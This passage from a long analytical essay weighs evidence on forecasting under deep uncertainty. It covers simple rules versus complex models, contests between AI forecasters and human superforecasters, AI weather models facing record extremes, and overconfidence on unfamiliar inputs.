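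The same trade-off affects investment. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the portfolio with the best expected return for a given level of risk, yet Harford reports that Markowitz split his own pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds. To use his method on 50 assets, an investor has to estimate 50 average returns and 1,275 variances and covariances. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 such methods with putting an equal share into every asset, and found that none was consistently better. Harford explains that, by their estimate, an investor with 50 assets would need 500 years of data for the calculated portfolio to beat equal shares reliably. Waiting for the data would not help, because no market behaves the same way for that long.

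Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected in 2010 that the calculated portfolios had done badly because they relied on average returns from short recent periods. They found that optimisation beat equal shares when it used longer records or simpler assumptions about returns. Their objection limits the result to cases where nobody has good estimates, which is usual under deep uncertainty. Equal shares also depend on how the options are listed. An investor who lists 49 stocks and one bond fund will hold 98% stocks, while one who lists a stock fund and a bond fund will hold 50%. Equal weighting of London's possible sea levels had the same problem.

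### One number against millions of searches

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. It underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009. Google revised it, but the new version overestimated flu for most of the period from 2011 to 2013. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues later tested a one-variable rule that predicted this week's share of doctor visits for flu would equal the latest official figure. That figure was about two weeks old, but the rule's average error was around half of Google's. When search habits changed suddenly, searches no longer predicted illness as they had before, but the rule still worked because its predictions reflected the new level of illness within a fortnight.

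The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, whose service was meant to work before official figures came out. A rule that copies the last figure is useless where nobody collects figures, and it lags at the start of every epidemic, when a warning is most useful. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of Flu Trends, showed that combining its estimates with the delayed official data worked better than using either alone. So the searches did contain useful information, and Google's mistake was to leave out the official data, which was an obvious variable to include.

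### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including a child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 variables for each family covering the years up to age nine. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on other families.

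The results were published in 2020. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best entries reduced the squared error by about a fifth for grades and material hardship, and by about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. The best machine-learning entries were only slightly better than the organisers' baseline, which used just four variables, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing when the child was nine. The teams tended to make large errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

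The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. Variance hurts complex methods most in these conditions, so a larger sample might have favoured them more. The result therefore does not prove that lives are unpredictable, but it is a reason not to expect a long list of facts about a case to make its future clear.

### Where there is no record to compare

All of these comparisons depended on having many similar cases with recorded outcomes, both to fit the weights and to determine whether people or rules had predicted better. Dawes considered the objection that the results might differ for important outcomes in the distant future, and answered that critics had failed to produce an example in 25 years. That is a fair reply about students or patients, whom researchers could follow for longer, but neither side can produce an example for flood barriers that must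 last until 2120.

A simple rule can be useful even without recorded outcomes. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and the city's policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Dawes recounts that Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on every criterion, then weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one that was also less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

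The method settled a dispute over values, but the council's agreement did not show that the experts' ratings were accurate. London's planners could likewise score the seven options for the Thames on cost, protection and damage to habitats and add up the scores, but the totals would still depend on somebody's untested estimate of how well each barrier will protect the city.

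## Forecasting contests between AI systems and people

The studies that Meehl and Dawes drew on compared people's predictions with those of rules, using outcomes that were already recorded. Language models need a different test because their training data may include past outcomes. Researchers therefore ask people and AI systems to predict events that have not happened yet, and score both once the outcomes are known.

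### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuing forecasting contest between AI systems and people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) calls it the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data and code.

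Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. With each market question, forecasters also receive the site's price, which the organisers record ten days before the forecasts are due. A price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens amounts to a 70% chance.

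The human side of the comparison is old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and AI systems have been answering newer ones ever since. Since some questions are harder than others, the organisers cannot simply compare Brier scores. For market questions they subtract the market's own squared error:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0). If the price was 0.7, the forecast was 0.8 and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled. On these, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had a Brier score of 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

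### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% of the time for two entries from xAI, and 14% of the time for one from Google DeepMind. None of these figures is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a small gap would be hard to detect. The overall score gives market and dataset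 questions equal weight, as Dominus points out, and the market half of the superforecasters' score rested on only 57 questions by August, compared with 521 settled dataset questions.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute gives this more weight than the results on dataset questions, where AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May. Language models are well suited to dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. Market questions often require judgement about new, one-off events.

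The institute warned that the comparison with 2024 relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also said the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its paper *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old forecasts from people. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally argue with one another and revise. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The institute's baseline is the median of the 39 people's forecasts, which removes much of the individual noise but doesn't give the other forecasters a fact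 that only one of them knew.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test what the institute says they test. Anyone can use sports tables and climate records to work on questions about Messi's goals or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection seems right to me for those two questions, but they aren't enough to tell what the others were like.

Its most damaging point is that a system can score well by repeating the crowd's opinion, without any judgement of its own. The institute had itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

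Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better. Before the rate cut of September 2025, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. However, the extra confidence improves the score on any one question very little. When a cut happens, a 92% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and a 100% forecast gets 0, where lower is better. If the Fed had not cut rates, the scores would have been about 0.85 and 1.

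### Whether anyone beat the market

Four weeks later, Dominus examined copying, using 423,396 settled forecasts on market questions. As of 11 August 2026, 527 entries had enough settled questions to test. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

The correction matters because 527 tests will produce some winners by chance. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, a test with a 2.5% false alarm rate would still flag about two as better than the market. Without the correction, the test flagged two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

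| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| The market price on the due date | 0 | |

Dominus argues that the results for these two should be read without correction, because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already done well on many of the same questions.

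Dominus writes that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, but the test used the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price, and 239 did no better than one who copied the newer price.

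On market questions, nearly all the apparent skill of the institute's own simple entries came from the crowd. The institute runs these models on the same questions with and without the market price, and reports results on the Brier Index, where higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters had the price too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Parity between the best AI system and the superforecasters therefore means that they improved on a crowd's opinion by similar small amounts, mostly on different questions.

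The Brier Index can also mislead because everyone's score falls when newer questions are harder for the market to predict. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, and Cassi's system stood at 76.6. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that people were still well ahead.

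The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Good Judgment complains that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date.

### Matches between professionals and bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having both sides answer the same questions in the same weeks. It matches ten paid "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their record on its site, against a team of ten AI systems, or bots. For the spring 2026 match, Metaculus reports that 173 bots entered a tournament with 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. The organisers picked the ten bots with the best scores on the other questions, so a bot could not join the team through luck in the match itself. They also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

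Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave a probability $b$ to what then happened and the Pros gave it $p$, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{b}{p}\right)$$

A score of zero is a tie. If the bots gave a 40% probability to something that happened and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score −69. An average of −20 means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the Pros to the things that happened, and an average of −1 means roughly 1% less.

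| Match | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the last of these on 1 December 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. It is wide enough to include a five-point lead for either side, but it excludes leads as large as those the Pros held in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every match "by a large margin", but the spring result was not published until 2 September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

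In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by the middle of 2027. The bots matched the Pros sooner than this suggested, but the comparison is not quite like for like. The projection accompanied a leaderboard of models that all run on one standard prompt, while the bots in the team are specialised systems with far more elaborate research methods.

In a combined ranking of individual Pros and bots, however, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. Somebody who wants bot forecasts as good as the Pros' therefore has to know which bots to use, and Metaculus knew only because it had scored them on a couple of hundred other questions.

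The human forecasters may be using AI too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do the same, a tie means that people with AI help did as well as AI alone.

### How a bot can win a cup and its team still not lead

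On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The bot beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

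This fits the team matches better than it seems to, because a cup rewards the best result among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the number of questions at about fifty and says that every forecasting competition involves a lot of luck. Suppose 100 entrants are equally skilled, one more is better by 10 points, and luck scatters everyone's total with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better entrant will win only about one cup in twelve, because at least one of the other 100 will usually be lucky enough to pass her. A team match removes much of this luck by averaging ten forecasters and ignoring who came first.

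The opponents also differ, since Metaculus chooses its Pros for their record, while cup entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. That favours entrants who revise their forecasts at all hours, which is easy for a bot. The team matches count only the forecast standing when the question closes.

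*Tetlock Among the Machines* compares cup placings to exhibition results, which seems about right. The comparison is somewhat more credible because the author's own company had finished third in the spring cup. Still, AI systems took three of the top five places, and luck explains one surprising success more easily than three, unless the three bots relied on similar models and were lucky together.

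Stories about betting profits need the same caution. The *Hindustan Times* article mentions a developer at Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. He is famous because he won, so his result may not be typical. In Alpha Arena, a set of contests in which eight leading AI models traded American technology shares, only 6 of 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Share trading also depends on the timing and size of each trade, so those losses are weak evidence of how well the models forecast events.

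### Thirty Kickstarter projects

Business decisions often involve ranking a few options. Csaszar and colleagues tested how well people and language models do this, using 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money, the people and models predicted which would raise the most. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

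The models and the people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The 346 managers, recruited online, made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into a single ranking. Three investors with business school training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without any technology.

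| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| The best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| The 346 managers together | 0.19 |
| The worst of the three investors | 0.04 |

Correlations based on only 30 projects are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the best model's true correlation could be between about 0.5 and 0.87, and the best investor's between about 0.1 and 0.7. The difference between the two had a p-value of 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the best model and the managers had a p-value of 0.001, so the evidence for it is much stronger.

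The researchers also identified the best of the 19 models only after the results were in, so some of its lead is probably luck that would disappear with a second set of projects. The GPT-5 models did nearly as well, mostly scoring between 0.67 and 0.71, but their rankings largely agreed with one another, so they are closer to one success than to several. Hindsight also affects the finding that no crowd of forecasters and no team of people and AI outperformed the best single model, because nobody could have known in November which model that would be. Claude models, which do well on most common benchmarks, came near the bottom of the models, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest.

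Three investors are too few to represent a profession, particularly when one of them did hardly better than chance. The managers had little reason to think hard about three pairs of projects for $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus. A language model wrote the project summaries, which left out the pictures and the number of backers that an investor would normally look at. Giving people and models the same information made the contest fair, but it may have removed the information people use best. The study gives good evidence that several models beat casual human judgement on this task, but only suggestive evidence that they beat experts.

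### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Planners usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing or another. Another Astral Codex Ten post reports conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was preparing a better test.

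Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose London tends to build a new barrier if the sea is rising fast and to keep the old one if it is rising slowly. The new barrier halves the risk of a flood in either case.

| Barrier | Flood risk, fast rise | Flood risk, slow rise | Chance that the rise is fast, given this barrier | Overall flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 1% | 80% | 8.2% |
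| Old | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |

A forecaster who gets every number right will say that floods are more likely if London builds the new barrier, because London builds it when the danger is greater, not because the barrier causes floods. To find the barrier's effect, the planner has to compare building it with not building it at the same speed of sea-level rise.

An AI system could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a panel of people but which a machine could work through at greater expense. At least one company tries something similar, but *Astral Codex Ten* reports no known studies of how well it works. Researchers can't rerun real events with one decision changed, so the institute's experts are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change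 a single decision and observe what follows. This properly measures causal forecasting within the rules of the game, but it can't show whether a system can identify the causes at work in an estuary.

### Decades ahead, and the progress of AI

There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the *Hindustan Times* article, found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skilled people can therefore forecast further ahead, but this result covers less than a year. *Astral Codex Ten* mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, all made by people. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks that human judgement still has an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters are too new for a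 rigorous test.

Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by removing all knowledge of recent decades from a model and asking it to forecast them. Developers already do something similar over shorter periods, giving their systems only old information and rerunning past questions. The method fails if information about the outcomes has leaked into the model's training, a problem that live contests are designed to avoid.

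There may also be little difference between AI systems and people on some long-range questions. The *Hindustan Times* article points out that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. If some questions about 2080 are similarly unpredictable, even the best person and the best AI system will do no better than chance on them.

According to *Astral Codex Ten*, top human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The blog cites their forecast from the summer of 2026 as an example of this failure. They gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

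Some experts see nothing strange in this record. Events that forecasters give a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and the misses here are connected. Five independent events with a 5% chance each will all happen about once in three million tries, but if all five depend on whether AI improves faster than expected, they may happen together 5% of the time. On this view, the record shows one large mistake, which is weak evidence about the next few years.

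Others suspect that the usual forecasting method does not suit AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, and Tetlock's experts did worse when they relied on one big theory. In forecasts about AI, however, people with a big theory, that models keep improving predictably as developers make them larger, may have done better than people who looked to precedent. This pattern fits Felin and Holweg's argument, although the theory in this case predicted progress in machines. We can't tell from the record so far which explanation is right, because a single long run of fast progress fits both. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help either, because, according to the institute's experts, the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

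### The questions that contests leave out

All these contests depend on questions that can be settled. Question writers have to state exactly what would count as a yes, name a source that will report it, and choose something that will be known soon. As *Astral Codex Ten* remarks, neither researchers nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result. Typical questions in the spring match asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April. Even so, the organisers had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions.

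This filter removes much of what makes uncertainty deep. Nobody can write a question about an outcome that nobody has thought of. A contest cannot score a dispute about whether to protect marshes or houses, because the dispute has no correct answer. If planners asked for a conditional forecast about each of London's seven options, six would never be scored, because London will choose only one. The remaining questions can also be fairly easy. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answer.

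AI systems may do worse against people on the excluded questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that their main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. Under deep uncertainty, the relevant history is short or missing. But that would hurt human forecasters too, since they start from the same frequencies, and no contest has shown that people do better than AI systems when those frequencies are unavailable.

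Good Judgment proposes a contest with questions from real decision-makers, a range of time horizons and regular updates. London could contribute questions about how much the water level in the estuary will rise by 2035, or whether the next review of its flood plan will bring another deadline forward. After ten years the city would know which forecasters, human or artificial, had been better at those questions. It would still have to judge how useful a good forecast for 2035 is for decisions about a barrier that has to last until 2120.

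## Performance when conditions depart from the training data

Forecasting contests test people and machines on the next few months, which mostly resemble the past. Conditions on the Thames in 2120 may not, because the sea will be higher and the climate warmer than at any time on record. This is a distribution shift, which means that people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it.

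Weather is a good place to study such shifts because AI models can be compared with physical models, which don't depend only on past records. A physical model starts from today's atmosphere and uses the equations of motion to calculate what happens next. An AI model learns from decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models now do better than physical models on most average scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, cite GraphCast, which beat ECMWF's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

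### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979–2015 with the strongest cyclones removed. They dropped every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals, roughly a Category 3 storm or stronger (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version that lost as much data at random but kept every strong storm. Two more versions each lost the strong storms of only one ocean, and a fifth had all the data. They trained five copies of each version and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

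The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast a pressure below 980 hPa, although the real storms fell below 970 hPa. If it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, officials relying on it would have prepared for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because this version scored about as well as the full version on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

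The versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them. Whether an event is unfamiliar to a model therefore depends on the physical processes behind it as well as on how extreme it is.

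Sun and colleagues expect newer AI models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same way. But FourCastNet was an early model, chosen partly because it took little compute to train. The experiment also compared versions of FourCastNet only with one another, not with a physical model or a human forecaster.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI weather forecasts with those of a physical model in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They looked for every time in 2020 when a patch of land was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can count many times because it covers many patches.

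ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, HRES, forecast all three kinds of record more accurately than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, which fits Lehman and colleagues' worry about systems that share a weakness. The results for 2018 were similar.

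*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair. The three AI models were trained to minimise either squared or absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES runs a single simulation, which can produce an extreme value.

Suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and a physical forecast varies by the same amount and has a correlation of 0.8 with the real temperature. Moving each forecast 20% of the way towards normal then gives the lowest squared error over all days.

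| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error when it is 12°C above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation | 2.5°C | 3.4°C |
| The same forecast, moved 20% towards normal | 2.4°C | 4.7°C |

The second forecast contains the same information as the first, yet it scores better on average and much worse on the extreme days. So smoothing could produce much of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because HRES was still better at identifying record days when every forecast could be raised or lowered by an adjustable amount, which should undo much of the smoothing.

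Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same moment. The share of forecasts in an ensemble that break a record gives the record's probability. For heat records in 2022, forecast three days ahead, two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble. A simple statistical correction improved the physical ensemble by 14%, closing only part of the gap.

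The result depends on what counts as the true temperature. ECMWF's operational analysis, which Wessel and colleagues used as their main reference, contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted records better than the AI ensembles three days ahead. Judged against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, by 7% and 10%. The study covers one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

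Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and concluded that physical models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. They left out preprints, so their review excludes Wessel and colleagues' result. They also found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrid systems, which combine a physical model with machine learning. It now seems uncertain whether physical models are still better for record heat, but the evidence against AI models is more consistent for the strength of storms.

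### Human forecasters in a difficult season

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that FGN, the model underlying WeatherNext 2, predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But FGN underestimated peak winds, which the physical ensemble predicted more accurately.

Human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center faced some of the same storms. They consult many models before issuing an official forecast every six hours. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. The official forecast of storm strength was more accurate than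 every model's at 12 and 96 hours, and about as accurate as DeepMind's at other lead times. Over three seasons, the official forecasts also correctly predicted more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did.

Human forecasters also found the season hard. For forecasts 60 to 120 hours ahead, the Center's errors in storm strength were 40–50% larger than its average for the previous five years. The errors of a simple statistical rule, based on past storms and current trends, rose by up to 90%. ECMWF's physical model also showed little or no skill at forecasting storm strength in the Atlantic. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), ECMWF's AI model showed no skill at this task.

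These results suggest that people can add something to the models' forecasts in unusual conditions, at least when they have several models to compare and aircraft measuring the storm. They don't show how well people would forecast without AI. This was the first season in which the Center used AI models in its live forecasts, so a forecaster who was right about a storm's strength may have been looking at DeepMind's forecast.

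More extreme training data might help AI models. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and produced a storm that turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with much lower pressure. Developers could train models on such storms, but the models would also learn any errors in the method that produced them.

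### Certainty where there are no data

Nothing in FourCastNet's output indicated that it had failed. A system that reports its confidence can be more misleading than one that doesn't, because some classifiers assign higher confidence to cases further from their training data.

Suppose a classifier has learned that the deadly mushrooms in a wood have caps about 4 centimetres wide and the edible ones about 8. It gives a mushroom with a cap $w$ centimetres wide a probability $P$ of being edible, where

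$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2(w-6)$$

For a cap of 8 centimetres, $P$ is 98%. For a cap of 20 centimetres, wider than any in the training data, the classifier gives a probability of about 7 in 10 trillion that the mushroom is deadly. Its confidence increases with distance from the border it has learned between the two groups.

Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network becomes highly confident in its answers when inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction. Such a network is made of straight-line pieces, and an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays on one piece. The gap between the scores for different answers then grows without limit, and confidence approaches 100%.

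In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of measuring uncertainty on images that they had blurred or otherwise altered. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the alterations became stronger. Adjusting a network's confidence using unaltered images calibrated it well on such images but much less well on altered ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best.

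The table shows more recent results from Wessel and colleagues' study. For each ensemble, it compares the number of heat records in 2022 with the number implied by the ensemble's probabilities three days ahead. It also gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Actual records ÷ expected records | Records hotter than every forecast |
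|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were close to calibrated on record heat, while the physical ensemble predicted far too few records. This is better than Ovadia's results would suggest, but the shift from the training data may be milder than it sounds, because a record temperature for London can be ordinary for Madrid, and the AI models were trained on data from both. At weather stations, about half of the records were hotter than every forecast from the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues also found calibration errors in the AI ensembles' cyclone forecasts.

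### When a system can recognise an unfamiliar case

A separate detector could flag unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person. Suppose it flags a share $\alpha$ of familiar cases by mistake and a share $\beta$ of unfamiliar ones correctly. Then

$$\beta - \alpha \le d$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that familiar and unfamiliar conditions give to any set of inputs. If the two produce the same inputs equally often, $d$ is zero and the detector does no better than chance. This happens when the inputs stay the same and only their meaning changes, as when identical houses begin to sell for less.

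A small shift is much easier to detect across many cases than in one. Suppose a measurement rises by half a standard deviation. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 13% of the new cases if it checks them one at a time. If it averages 100 independent cases, it will detect the shift more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging is useful for daily tides, which provide many cases, but not for a single decision about a barrier.

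The detector's designer also has to assume something about what unfamiliar cases will look like, because any detector that leaves some inputs unflagged will miss a new kind of case that produces only those inputs. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath used this kind of reasoning in 2021 to show that no method can beat chance against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a system cannot in general learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when they overlap with familiar ones, and found conditions under which it can.

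In Sun and colleagues' study of cyclones, a simple check against the training data would have raised an alarm when a forecast started from a storm with a pressure below 988 hPa. The check would have missed the same storm a day earlier, when it still looked like many others in the training data and only its future was unprecedented. Conformal margins of error do not solve this problem, because their guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with old ones.

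### Language models and ageing knowledge

A language model's predictions can become less accurate as time passes after its training data end. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) measures this decline with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions about what will happen. Over about four years, the models' accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. When the models could look up earlier news articles, their accuracy fell less but still clearly declined.

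Part of the fall may be a loss of hindsight rather than forecasting skill. Daily Oracle is a backtest, a test on past events, and the models' training data may have included answers to the older questions. Telling a model to ignore those answers doesn't remove the advantage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore outcomes in their training data and models whose training data didn't include them. Searches can also leak answers if someone has updated a web page without changing its date.

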